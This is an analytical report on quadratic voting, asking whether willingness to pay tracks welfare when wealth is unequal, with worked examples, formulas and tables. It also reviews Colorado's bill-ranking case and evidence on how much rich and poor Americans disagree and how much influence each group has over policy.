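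Voting with credits also took more effort. Respondents had to watch a 90-second video, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that two people who cast three votes each for a policy may not care about it equally.

### Colorado and Taiwan

Public bodies have mostly used credits to set priorities. In April 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives each received 100 credits to rank 107 bills competing for limited funds. A bill on equal pay came first with 60 votes, and nobody spent all their credits on one bill. In Taiwan, judges of the Presidential Hackathon, a government competition for public-service projects, had 99 credits each, one too few to cast ten votes for a single project. The city council of Gramado in Brazil has used quadratic voting to choose its priorities for the year.

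Colorado's experiment ended up in court. Legislators voted through a private link, and RadicalxChange, which ran the system, sent back only the totals and destroyed the individual records. In January 2024, Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024) held that quadratic voting was lawful and useful, but that this version broke the state's open meetings law. The legislators argued that anonymity was essential and that the rankings did not decide anything. The judge replied that setting priorities is part of making policy, and that voters are entitled to know how their representatives do it.

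The rankings' effect on which bills passed is unclear. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reports that highly ranked bills usually passed more often. A bill to buy cameras for detecting wildfires repeatedly died in the House without a public vote after ranking low. But a bill for an "In God We Trust" licence plate became law despite coming last. Republicans didn't take part, and a popular bill might have passed without any ranking. We can therefore learn little from Colorado about how people would spend credits if the results were binding.

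The court's order allowed Democrats to keep quadratic voting if they made it fully transparent. Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* reports that in April 2024 they instead used an ordinary online survey, in which each legislator could choose a limited number of bills, and published everyone's answers.

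## Does willingness to pay track welfare when wealth is unequal?

Giving every voter the same budget of credits keeps wealth out of a vote. If people pay in dollars instead, their votes reflect willingness to pay, which is the right measure under the efficiency criterion but may be a poor one under the welfare criterion. Laurence and Sher worked out when the two criteria lead to the same decision.

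### From welfare to votes

In the model, a person gets welfare u_i from the decision and additional welfare from her wealth. Payments for votes are small compared with what people own, so each person's marginal utility of money, b_i, stays the same however many votes she buys.

Under quadratic voting, people buy votes in proportion to their willingness to pay, u_i / b_i. If one more vote has a chance p of changing the result, the number is

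v = (p / 2) × (u_i / b_i)

With logarithmic welfare, the surgeon with $1,000,000 therefore buys ten times as many votes as the teacher with $100,000 when both care equally.

Laurence and Sher prove that no other price fixes this, as long as everyone faces the same prices. Lalley and Weyl showed that if a dollar were worth the same to everyone, only the squared price would pick the better option for every possible set of stakes. Every other price therefore fails in that case, and the squared price fails when a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. With the squared price, the surgeon would outvote three teachers who each cared as much as she did, even though the teachers together had more welfare at stake.

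### When rich and poor have the same mix of views

This bias does no harm if wealth is unrelated to what people want. For example, suppose a town has 80 poor people and 20 rich people, and a dollar is worth a fifth as much to the rich. In both groups, 40% would gain 3 units of welfare from a proposal and 60% would lose 1. The poor would gain 48 in total and the rich would gain 12, for a sum of 60. Weighting by willingness to pay counts the rich five times as heavily, which raises the sum to 108, but it is positive either way. A majority vote would reject the proposal by 60 to 40.

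Laurence and Sher show that quadratic voting does at least as well as any other rule, including a headcount, when each stake is equally common among rich and poor. Everyone within a group has the same b_i, so the group's votes favour whichever option is better for that group. If both groups have the same mix of stakes, the same option is better for both.

The condition is stricter than it looks, because a person's stake includes what she has to pay. Suppose a park would add 0.001 to everyone's welfare before counting its cost. If the town charges everyone a flat $300, the charge lowers a teacher's welfare by 0.003 and a surgeon's by 0.0003, so the teacher ends up 0.002 worse off and the surgeon 0.0007 better off. Three teachers would pay $600 in total to stop the park and one surgeon would pay $700 to get it, so money-weighted voting approves a park that lowers total welfare. With a tax of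 0.05% of wealth instead, each teacher would pay $50, the surgeon would pay $500, and all four would want the park. The way a town pays for a project can therefore split the vote by wealth even if people have identical tastes.

### When they want different things

Now suppose 80 poor people own $100,000 each, 20 rich people own $500,000 each, and all the poor want one outcome while all the rich want the other. With logarithmic welfare, an extra dollar again adds five times as much welfare for a poor person as for a rich one. If we count 0.001 of welfare as one unit, each rich person would lose 1 unit from a proposal and each poor person would gain u_P units.

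The proposal raises total welfare if the 80 poor people's combined gain, 80 × u_P, exceeds the 20 rich people's combined loss of 20 units, which means u_P must be above 0.25. Each rich person would pay $500 to stop the proposal, and each poor person would pay $100 per unit of welfare she gains. Supporters would pay more in total than opponents only if 80 × $100 × u_P exceeds 20 × $500, which means u_P must be above 1.25. The proposal always wins a headcount, 80 to 20.

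| Gain to each poor person | Better for welfare | Headcount | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Reject | Approves | Rejects |
| 0.25 to 1.25 | Approve | Approves | Rejects |
| Above 1.25 | Approve | Approves | Approves |

In the first row, a majority that barely cares overrides a minority that cares a lot. In the second, a rich minority blocks something that matters more to everyone else. Laurence and Sher conclude that neither rule is better for all polarised issues.

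The two mistakes can differ in size, though. At worst, a headcount here approves a proposal that gives the poor almost nothing, losing nearly 20 units, while money-weighted voting rejects one that would give each poor person almost 1.25, forgoing nearly 80. How often each mistake happens depends on which proposals come up for a vote and how often issues divide rich from poor.

The comparison also changes if the poor are a minority. Suppose 60 people are rich and would each lose 1, while 40 are poor. The proposal is now worth approving if u_P is above 1.5, but it always fails under a headcount. Under money-weighted voting, it passes only if u_P is above 7.5. Money-weighted voting therefore never does worse than a headcount in this case, and it does better when u_P is above 7.5. So the welfare argument against selling votes depends on the poor being a majority.

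Posner and Weyl expect the squared price to limit the influence of the rich. They calculate that Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire former prime minister of Italy, could have bought 50,000 votes for €2.5 billion, about half his fortune. That is less than 0.2% of the votes in an Italian general election. But this compares him with people who cast one whole vote each, whereas most people in a large electorate would buy only a small fraction of a vote. If 30 million voters bought a hundredth of a vote each, they would have 300,000 votes in total, only six times as many as Berlusconi.

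A wealthy class can win without anyone like Berlusconi. In the town with 20 rich people, each buys only a few votes, so the squared price hardly limits them. They win because there are 20 of them and each counts five times as much as a poor person with the same stake.

### How fast marginal utility falls

The upper threshold of 1.25 depends on the assumption of logarithmic welfare, under which b_i falls in proportion to wealth. If b_i instead falls in proportion to wealth raised to some power η, the threshold becomes

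0.25 × 5^η

The lower threshold stays at 0.25 because it doesn't involve money. A higher η therefore widens the range in which money-weighted voting gives the wrong result and a headcount gives the right one.

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, collected British estimates of η for the Treasury. Economists have tried to measure it in several ways:

- Life satisfaction. If people report how satisfied they are, researchers can see how much less an extra pound adds at higher incomes. A 2008 study by Richard Layard and colleagues put η at about 1.32, although its margin of error included 1.
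- Income tax. Suppose a government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare. Then η is ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate). Someone who pays 20% of her income in tax and 30% on her last pound implies an η of 1.6. Actual British tax schedules give about 1.5.
- Saving. If people hardly change their plans when interest rates rise, they must dislike having much less in one year than in another, which suggests a high η. British data give about 1.6.
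- Insurance. People who pay a lot to avoid a loss must expect to miss the money badly. Purchases of insurance give about 2.19.

None of these sources measures exactly what the welfare criterion requires. Governments consider revenue, avoidance and political bargaining as well as fairness when they set taxes. Saving depends partly on whether people can borrow. Freeman and Groom consider insurance one of the less direct sources because a person's dislike of risk may differ from a society's dislike of inequality. They think the value most likely lies between 1 and 1.5, and they recommend 1.25. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to weighing costs and benefits, uses 1.3 to compare gains to richer and poorer households.

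| Basis for the estimate | η | Upper threshold for u_P |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic welfare | 1 | 1.25 |
| Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| HM Treasury's figure | 1.3 | 2.03 |
| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | 2.09 |
| Income tax | 1.5 | 2.80 |
| Saving | 1.6 | 3.28 |
| Insurance | 2.19 | 8.49 |

The estimates mostly describe income or spending rather than wealth, so the last column is only a rough guide. But nearly all of them imply a higher threshold than the logarithm does. At an η of 1.5, a rich minority could block a proposal that gave each poor person 2.7 times what each rich person would lose, even if poor people outnumbered rich people four to one.

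Laurence and Sher add that better data couldn't completely settle the matter. Even if two people take exactly the same gambles, somebody still has to judge how much a loss to one matters compared with a loss to the other.

### Close votes on issues unrelated to wealth

Willingness to pay tracks welfare perfectly in Laurence and Sher's first case because rich and poor have exactly the same mix of stakes. In a real electorate, the mix would match only on average. By chance, slightly more of the rich would be on one side, which can change the result of a close vote.

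The following calculation of how much this matters is original to this report. It assumes a large electorate in which each person's stake is drawn independently from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero so that neither side starts with an advantage. Stakes are independent of wealth. Everyone votes, and under the money rule everyone buys votes in proportion to u_i / b_i.

Each rule produces a total, and the better rule is the one whose total follows the true welfare sum more closely. A headcount replaces each stake with +1 or −1, so its correlation with the welfare sum is

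E|u| / √E[u²]

where E means the average over people. Money goes wrong because it multiplies each stake by 1/b. One person's stake tells us nothing about another's, so terms that involve two different people cancel out on average, and the correlation is

E[u² / b] / √(E[u²] × E[u² / b²]) = E[1/b] / √E[1/b²] = 1 / √(1 + CV²)

The u² terms drop out because stakes are unrelated to wealth. CV is the coefficient of variation of 1/b, its standard deviation divided by its mean. It is zero if a dollar is worth the same to everyone and rises with inequality. In a large electorate, each correlation also equals the share of the possible gain over a coin toss that the rule achieves.

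A headcount's accuracy therefore depends only on how much stakes vary, and money's accuracy depends only on how much 1/b varies.

| How stakes vary | Headcount's share of the possible gain | CV above which a headcount beats money |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same amount at stake | 100% | 0 |
| Evenly spread between zero and a maximum | 87% | 0.58 |
| Normal distribution | 80% | 0.76 |
| Exponential distribution | 71% | 1.00 |
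| One person in 100 cares 100 times as much | 20% | 4.95 |

In the town where a fifth of people are five times as rich as the rest, CV is 0.89 with logarithmic welfare, and money-weighted voting achieves 75% of the possible gain. This is slightly worse than a headcount if stakes follow a normal distribution, slightly better if they follow an exponential one, and far better if a few people care intensely. If η is 1.3 instead of 1, money-weighted voting achieves 65%.

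Money's share can't fall below 45% in this town, however rich the rich become. In the limit, only the 20 rich people have any influence, but their views are unrelated to their wealth, so those views are a random sample of the town's.

When stakes follow a normal distribution, a headcount can win without extreme inequality. If wealth is lognormal (its logarithm follows a normal distribution) and welfare is logarithmic, CV reaches the 0.76 required once the person at the 90th percentile is about 2.4 times as rich as the median. With an η of 1.3, 1.9 times as rich is enough. Wealth in most countries is far more unequal than that, although incomes are less unequal than wealth.

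All of this applies only to near ties. When one side clearly has more welfare at stake and views are unrelated to wealth, chance differences between the views of rich and poor hardly matter in a large electorate, so money-weighted voting almost certainly favors the right side. A headcount can still be reliably wrong in such cases, as it was about the park. Headcounts often do better on close issues, unless a few people hold most of the stakes.

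### Charging the rich more for votes

If the trouble is that votes follow u_i / b_i, the town could cancel out the b_i by charging richer people more. Under wealth-adjusted pricing, v votes cost

c = (k / b) × v²

where k is a constant that sets the general level of prices. An extra vote now costs about 2kv / b dollars. Each dollar costs the voter b in welfare, so the extra vote costs her 2kv in welfare, whatever her wealth. She buys p × u_i / 2k votes, which is proportional to her stake alone. Laurence and Sher prove that, among rules that let the price depend on b, only this one always picks the option with the larger welfare sum. (They assume, as before, that everyone sees the same chance of changing the result.)

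With logarithmic welfare, 1/b is a person's wealth, so everyone pays the same percentage of their wealth for the same number of votes. If one vote costs 0.001%, two cost 0.004% and ten cost 0.1%. The teacher would pay $100 for ten votes and the surgeon $1,000.

Posner and Weyl suggest a similar scheme as a fallback, in which people would pay a share of their income that rises with the square of the number of votes. They expect it to bring smaller gains than ordinary quadratic voting. They are right if gains are measured by efficiency, but the gains could easily be larger if measured by welfare.

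Unlike ordinary quadratic voting, the formula needs a value for b. If η is 1.3, the surgeon should pay 20 times as much as the teacher for the same number of votes. If η is 1.5, she should pay 32 times as much, and with the figure from insurance it would be 155 times. People with the same wealth can also differ in how much they need money. A teacher who has to pay for a carer at home may miss $100 more than a colleague with the same savings would.

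Tax authorities usually know less about people's wealth than about their income, and this scheme would give the rich one more reason to hide what they own. It would also encourage them to buy votes through other people. A surgeon who would have to pay $1,000 for ten votes could instead give a sympathetic teacher $100 to buy them. The town would have to ban such arrangements and find a way to detect them.

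Laurence and Sher's own objections are mainly moral and political. They think the basic rules of voting should last a long time and shouldn't depend on a speculative judgement about how much a poor person's dollar matters. They also expect many citizens to resent any wealth test for voting, even one that favours the poor.

The second worry seems fair. The first applies to ordinary quadratic voting as well, because charging everyone the same dollar price assumes that a dollar is equally important to rich and poor, which very few people believe. Any rule based on money has to compare rich and poor somehow, and an η of 1 is probably closer to the truth than an η of 0.

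### Transfers from poor to rich

Defenders of quadratic voting have several reasons to think that willingness to pay tracks welfare better than the two-class example suggests. One is that the rich can't use their votes simply to take money from the poor. The rich will pay more than the poor for a nicer park, but neither group will pay more than a dollar to gain a dollar.

Posner and Weyl imagine a scheme that takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives $50 to everyone in the richest 1%. A rich person would spend at most $49 on votes, which buys seven. In a population of a hundred, one person would receive the $50 and fifty would each lose $1. If each of the fifty spends a quarter of a dollar on half a vote, they have 25 votes and easily block the scheme.

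But at half a vote, an extra vote costs about $1, and a person with only $1 at stake would pay this only if she were certain that an extra vote would change the result. If everyone instead thinks the chance is 1%, the rich person buys a quarter of a vote and each of the fifty buys a two-hundredth. Those fifty purchases also add up to a quarter, so the vote is tied.

Laurence and Sher find the same deadlock in the general case. The winners from a transfer gain exactly what the losers lose, so both sides are willing to pay the same amount. In practice, the cost of running the scheme would usually be enough to defeat it, so Posner and Weyl's conclusion more or less holds even though their arithmetic doesn't support it.

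Transfers to the poor fail for the same reason. Suppose a tax takes $50 from the rich person and, after expenses, gives the fifty poor people 90 cents each. They gain $45 in total, so the rich person outbids them. If a dollar is worth five times as much to the poor, they would have gained 4.5 times as much welfare as the rich person lost.

The argument also doesn't protect the poor from policies that combine a transfer with some other benefit. For example, quadratic voting approves a change in the law that gives a surgeon $1,100 and costs ten teachers $100 each, because it produces a net gain of $100. With logarithmic welfare, the teachers lose about nine times as much as the surgeon gains. If the town then voted on making the surgeon compensate the teachers, the vote would end in another deadlock, because the proposal would be worth $1,000 to the teachers and cost the surgeon $1,000.

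### What the refund is worth

Posner and Weyl argue that much of the money the rich pay for influence goes to people who need it more, because voters share the proceeds equally.

In the town with 80 poor people and 20 rich people, suppose each poor person gains 1 unit from the proposal and each rich person loses 1. Everyone thinks a vote has a 1% chance of changing the result. Each rich person buys two and a half votes for $6.25, and each poor person buys half a vote for 25 cents. The proposal fails by 50 votes to 40. The town divides the $145 it collected equally, so everyone gets back $1.45, and each poor person is $1.20 better off than if nobody had paid for votes. But the rejected proposal was worth $100 to her. Across the whole town, the transfer makes up for about 1% of the welfare lost by rejecting the proposal.

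The refund can also move money from the poor to the rich, since it takes money from people who care about an issue and gives it to people who don't. Suppose the town votes on whether to close a clinic worth $100 to each of the 80 poor people and nothing to the rich. Each poor person spends 25 cents on votes and gets 20 cents back, while each rich person spends nothing and also gets 20 cents.

Laurence and Sher call the effect of the refund ambiguous, and they remove it from their model by sending each payment to an outsider who values a dollar as much as the payer does. Removing the refund makes little difference in a large electorate, where people pay very little for votes compared with what they have at stake. Refunds there are too small to do much harm or to compensate the poor.

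### Redistribution as insurance

Posner and Weyl also argue that people would vote for redistribution because it insures them. If ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, all of them may want a scheme in which the lucky nine pay $1,000 each and the unlucky one receives $9,000. On average, each person pays in as much as she takes out, but the money arrives when she needs it most. The scheme is a public good, and it would pass under quadratic voting.

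Once everyone knows who the unlucky person is, the scheme is a pure transfer. She would pay up to $9,000 for it and the others would pay $9,000 in total to stop it, so quadratic voting is deadlocked. If the scheme has any running costs, it fails. Posner and Weyl accept that when people already know their fate, quadratic voting would eliminate redistributive taxes altogether. They think real voters know only part of their fate, and are uncertain enough about the rest that the result would resemble what people would choose if they knew nothing about themselves.

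Laurence and Sher reply that if people really were that uncertain, they would all agree, and any sensible voting rule would work. But different groups face different risks. Someone who grew up in poverty or was born with a disability can't insure against it afterwards, and quadratic voting gives no special weight to helping such people. This reply is convincing for disadvantages that people already have, but less so for illness and unemployment, which can still happen to people with good jobs.

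A headcount doesn't reliably protect the unlucky either. Once the ten people know their fate, they reject the scheme by nine votes to one. Posner and Weyl cite a model by Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard in which a flat tax pays for equal grants and the voter with the median income chooses the rate. If she earns nearly as much as the average, she gains little from the tax and keeps it low, even if some people are desperately poor. Majority rule also lets the richer 51% vote to take money from the poorer 49%. Quadratic voting would at least make that difficult.

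Some of the rich also want to help the poor. If a third of voters care passionately about poverty and the rest hardly think about it, that third may lose under one person, one vote, while quadratic voting lets them buy extra votes. But how much the poor benefit then depends on how generous the rich are.

### The argument from an optimal income tax

A more ambitious reply is that public decisions should ignore distribution because the tax system can address it. Hylland and Zeckhauser argued in 1979 that distributional goals should affect taxes but not the choice of government programmes. The economist Louis Kaplow developed the argument in 2004.

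In one version, the government adjusts taxes whenever it adopts a policy. It could approve the change that gives a surgeon $1,100 and costs ten teachers $100 each, then raise taxes by $1,050 at the surgeon's income level and cut them by $105 at the teachers' level. The surgeon would end up $50 ahead and each teacher $5 ahead. Because the tax changes only offset what people at each income level gained or lost from the policy, they needn't weaken anyone's incentive to work.

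This is a good argument for making both changes together, but not for making the first alone. Laurence and Sher point out that if governments routinely compensated the losers, nearly every vote would be unanimous. An income tax also treats two teachers with the same salary the same way, even when the policy hurts only one of them.

Weyl made a bolder claim, which needs no adjustment. If the government has already set income taxes at the level that is best for total welfare, moving another dollar from rich to poor would not help, because higher taxes would discourage people from earning and reduce the revenue available for everyone. A dollar then adds the same amount to total welfare whoever receives it. A surgeon benefits less from an extra dollar than a teacher would, but the prospect of earning it encourages people to become surgeons and pay more tax. With taxes set this way, the efficiency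 and welfare criteria agree. Weyl told Laurence and Sher that rich countries are close enough to this ideal for the conclusion to hold approximately.

Laurence and Sher doubt that any country's taxes are close enough to ideal, and they note that nobody has said how close they would need to be. The argument works best for small policies, but democracies vote on large ones too. A voting rule also has to work in bad times, when taxes may be far from ideal.

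Another objection concerns issues that have little to do with income. Suppose opponents of same-sex marriage are richer than its supporters and would pay more to get their way. If a large sum of money moved from the opponents to the supporters, the supporters might be willing to pay more than the opponents, even though nobody on either side had come to care more or less about marriage. The transfer would then have changed the efficient decision without changing the case for or against same-sex marriage.

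Weyl could answer that the extra dollars people would give up are worth the same to society whoever ends up with them. That is true if taxes are ideal. But the government doesn't collect an extra $1,000 in tax when a surgeon gets her way on marriage. She gains 0.001 units of welfare, the same as a teacher who would have paid $100. The tax argument is therefore more plausible for policies that change people's incomes than for those that affect them in other ways.

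### The same choice in cost-benefit analysis

Governments already make many decisions by adding up willingness to pay. Before approving a road or a pollution rule, officials often estimate what the people affected would pay for the benefits and compare the total with the costs. Posner and Weyl point out that this gives more weight to the rich, but doubt that rich and poor differ enough in what they want for it to matter much. As an exception to the practice, they mention that American regulators value every life the same, even though richer people would pay more to reduce their risk of dying.

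Officials can correct for wealth by giving more weight to money that goes to poorer people. The formula in the Green Book's February 2026 edition is

welfare weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for household size. If the national median is £40,000, a group with a median of £20,000 gets a weight of 2.46 and a group with £80,000 gets 0.41. Suppose a road scheme is worth £3 million to the richer group and costs the poorer one £1 million. Without weights it gains £2 million, but with them it loses about £1.2 million.

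HM Treasury allows analysts to use these weights but requires them to show the unweighted figures alongside. In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended lowering the exponent to 1.25, mainly so that the government would use the same value for these weights as for comparing present and future generations. At that value, the road scheme would still lose about £1.1 million.

British departments have been working out when the weights are useful. In its guidance, MHCLG, the housing ministry, calls them most relevant to policies that help people on low incomes more than others. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how benefits passing from one market into another can complicate their use. If a new railway station raises nearby rents, for example, a benefit that seems to go to poor tenants may end up with their landlords.

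The United States briefly moved in the same direction when it revised Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. According to *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025), the November 2023 revision allowed agencies to use weights based on the marginal utility of income. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but the budget office withdrew it early in 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports.

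Economists who reviewed the revision still disagree about weights. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, wants the main estimate of a policy's net benefits to use ordinary market values, with separate figures to show which groups gain and lose. Decision-makers can then judge how much a gain to the poor should count. This is a reasonable way to advise a minister, but a voting rule can't leave the question open, because it has to set a price for votes before anyone knows the result.

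## Do rich and poor disagree, and how much does money already decide?

Money-weighted voting does the most harm on issues that divide rich and poor, so the case against selling votes depends partly on how often the two disagree.

How much the poor would lose from priced votes also depends on what those votes would replace. Posner and Weyl want to compare quadratic voting with politics as it is, or could realistically become, rather than with an ideal in which everyone has an equal say. Rich people already pay for campaigns and lobbyists. If money decides most questions anyway, the poor have less to lose from a market in votes.

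### What rich and poor want

*On the Limits to Inequality in Representation* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2008) compares the views of the poorest, middle and richest thirds of Americans on eight kinds of government spending. It uses General Social Survey data from 24 years between 1973 and 2004, with about 350 people in each third answering each year. The table shows the percentage who thought the government spent too little minus the percentage who thought it spent too much, averaged over those years.

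| | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | +54 | +61 | +62 |
| Health | +62 | +62 | +57 |
| Environment | +55 | +59 | +59 |
| Defence | −18 | −18 | −20 |
| Welfare | −8 | −31 | −41 |

The poorest and richest thirds differed much only on welfare spending, and none of the other gaps was statistically significant. Across all eight areas, the two groups leaned in opposite directions only 5% of the time, so a yes-or-no vote on whether to spend more would usually have gone the same way in both. Americans differed far more by party. On health, for example, the figure was +68 among Democrats and +45 among Republicans.

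Even on welfare, the poorest and richest thirds were on opposite sides only 29% of the time. When they were, the middle third usually sided with the rich, so the poor would probably have lost under equal voting too. Money-weighted voting does no extra harm when the poor are a minority that would lose anyway. But differences between rich and poor still matter for how much a government spends. Soroka and Wlezien estimate that welfare spending would be 18% higher if politicians followed the middle third instead of the richest, and that following the poorest third would produce about three times that increase.

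Rich and poor people also disagreed about taxes, though less than about welfare. In 1996, 46% of the richest third thought taxes on high incomes were too high, compared with 31% of the poorest third.

These small gaps help the case for priced votes, but they don't show that stakes are unrelated to wealth. Respondents said only whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount. A woman who would lose her home without a benefit gives the same answer as a neighbour who mildly approves of it. The question also didn't mention who would pay, and rich and poor people who like parks equally can still disagree about how their town should pay for one.

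The richest third also includes many people who aren't rich. In 2011, the political scientists Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Only 35% of them thought the federal government should spend whatever it takes to give every child a really good public school, compared with 87% of the general public. Only 40% supported a minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, compared with 78% of the public. The sample was small and came from one city, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance. Other surveys found that roughly the top 4% of earners were more conservative than average on economic questions and more liberal on social ones.

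Leaving out the very rich makes little difference when predicting a headcount, but a large one when predicting the result of priced votes. The richest 1% of American households own about 30% of the country's wealth. If welfare is logarithmic in wealth and everyone cares equally, they would buy about 30% of the votes. Posner and Weyl doubt that rich and poor want different enough things to affect policy much, and point out that billionaires have funded both sides of the debate on climate change. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the Chicago survey suggests the wealthiest Americans tend to be on the same side.

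### Who gets their way

The best-known evidence on whose opinions affect policy comes from the political scientist Martin Gilens. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) describes his method. Gilens collected survey questions on 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. He estimated support for each change among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether it became law within four years.

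Proposals were more likely to pass when poor, middle-income or affluent people liked them, although support from the affluent made more difference than support from the poor. When Gilens looked only at proposals on which support in two groups differed by more than ten percentage points, he found that policy still followed the affluent but had almost no connection with what poor and middle-income people wanted.

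In 2014 Gilens and Page included the positions of interest groups in their analysis and concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence". Bashir (2015) notes that journalists, not Gilens and Page, called this an oligarchy.

The affluent people in these data are around the 90th percentile of income, well below the very rich. Enns points out that a family at that level had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Such families seem unlikely to control national policy. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires held much of the influence they had found, but they had no data on what those people wanted.

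### Why agreement hides influence

When two groups nearly always want the same thing, it is hard to tell which one officials are listening to. Across the proposals Gilens studied, support among the affluent and support among middle-income people had a correlation of 0.94. In a standard regression, a correlation that high makes the margin of error on each group's separate influence nearly three times as large as it would be if their opinions were unrelated.

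Looking only at proposals on which rich and poor disagree can hide a group's influence. A commenter on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog gave an example. Suppose 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich favour one proposal, and the figures are reversed for another. If officials give both groups equal weight, each proposal has average support of 50% and the same chance of passing. Neither group then appears to have any influence, although each has half.

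Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, counted wins and losses in Gilens's data instead. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people disagreed on only 185 proposals, or about one in ten. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%, a difference small enough to be chance. The poor did worse, as proposals that only they supported passed about 19% of the time, compared with about 38% for those that only the affluent supported.

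In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns showed that even on issues where the middle class and the affluent differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if officials had followed only the middle class. The proposals that middle-income people liked most were usually also the ones the affluent liked most.

In the 2026 paper, Enns argues that Gilens's focus on disagreements produced an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern holds within each of two sets of data but disappears in the combined data. In an invented example of how this can happen, the affluent favor proposals A and B more than the poor do, and the poor favor C and D more than the affluent do.

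| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 18% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 30% |

From A to B, support among the poor rises by 30 points and the chance of passing rises by 12. The same is true from C to D. But if we combine all four, the poor seem to have no influence, because the chance of passing averages 30% whether 20%, 50% or 80% of them are in favour. Support among the affluent still seems to make a large difference.

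Enns found a pattern like this in the real data. It weakens Gilens's evidence that officials ignore the poor, but it doesn't show that officials listen to the poor. Support among the affluent also rises by 30 points between A and B, so officials who cared only about richer people could produce the same result. Suppose 50% of the very rich favour A, 80% favour B, 20% favour C and 50% favour D. The chance of passing is then 10% plus four-tenths of their support in all four cases, whatever anyone else thinks. Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't show whether officials respond more to some income groups than to others.

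Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), asked whether the political conclusion had changed, since proposals were still more likely to become law when the affluent liked them more than the poor did. Enns replied that something else must explain this pattern, because officials don't have detailed enough figures and so could hardly be comparing the two groups' support. One possible explanation is the influence of the very rich, whose views may differ from the poor's in the same direction as the affluent's, but by more. Gelman and Enns agree that political influence probably rises substantially with income above the 90th percentile, and that these surveys can't measure it.

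Enns found that policy followed the opinions of the public as a whole, even after he accounted for the positions of business and other interest groups. This makes it hard to defend the claim that money already decides everything.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell (2023) studied about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries over nearly forty years and found that proposals the rich supported were more likely to pass than proposals the poor supported. According to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*, the countries differed from one another by more than rich and poor differed within them, and campaign finance rules didn't help explain why. In *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe*, Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues found a bias towards the affluent in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway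 and Sweden, but they used Gilens's design, so Enns's criticism may apply to them too.

*Whose preferences matter for redistribution?* (Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues, 2025) compares 93 countries and reaches a different result. The preferences of people with lower social and economic status predicted the actual amount of redistribution better than the preferences of people in the middle or at the top. Redistribution is one of the issues on which the interests of rich and poor conflict most clearly, so this result counts against the view that the rich always win. But people may come to want roughly what their government already does, and a comparison of countries at one time can't rule that out.

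### Donations and lobbying as a signal

Some economists think that political spending already works partly like a price on votes, because people spend more on issues that matter more to them. In 1983 Gary Becker described a model in which groups compete for influence by spending money on political pressure. Suppose a tariff would earn steelmakers $60 million and cost a million car buyers $100 each. The buyers would lose $100 million in total, so together they have reason to spend more than the steelmakers do. Becker argued that such competition tends to favour efficient policies.

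But the buyers first have to organise. Each of them would rather let the others pay for a campaign, while a few steel companies can easily agree to share the cost. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman built this difference into a model in 1994. As Langtry (2024), in *Inside the West Wing*, explains, models of this type assume that the government cares about both social welfare and what it receives for itself. In Grossman and Helpman's version, organised groups offer contributions that depend on what the government does, and it ends up choosing the policy with the highest value of

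a × (everyone's total gain) + (organised groups' total gain)

Here a is the weight the government puts on welfare relative to contributions, and the model measures gains in money. If a is 1, the steelmakers' gain counts twice and the buyers' loss counts once, so the tariff passes by $120 million to $100 million. If the buyers were organised too, it would fail by $200 million to $120 million. Lobbying therefore follows the efficiency criterion when everyone is organised, but otherwise it favours the organised groups. Even if everyone were organised, a surgeon's gain would count for more than a teacher's gain of equal welfare, because the surgeon would pay more for it.

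Langtry's own model suggests another reason why spending may be a poor guide to intensity. A government with limited political capital lets some groups have their way and uses their contributions to win other fights. Langtry's example is the Obama administration's healthcare reform, in which the administration dropped a plan to allow imports of cheaper medicines. In return, the drug industry promised $80 billion towards wider insurance, and its trade association was willing to spend $150 million on supportive advertising. The deal reflected how much the industry cared about prices, but patients who would have bought the cheaper medicines could not make a comparable offer.

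A small number of people supply a large share of American campaign money. The campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness calculated that 100 billionaire families spent $2.6 billion on the 2024 federal elections, about a sixth of the total. Elon Musk alone spent about $290 million. Organisations also reported spending about $4.4 billion on federal lobbying that year. Posner and Weyl think limits on donations could raise or lower welfare, because donations let people with intense preferences affect politics but also favour the wealthy.

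### Would squared prices curb the rich?

Posner and Weyl think quadratic voting would reduce this advantage, since even €2.5 billion would buy Silvio Berlusconi only 50,000 votes. But if about 34 million other voters each bought a hundredth of a vote, he would hold about 13% of the total. He could then overturn any result in which the other votes split more evenly than about 57 to 43.

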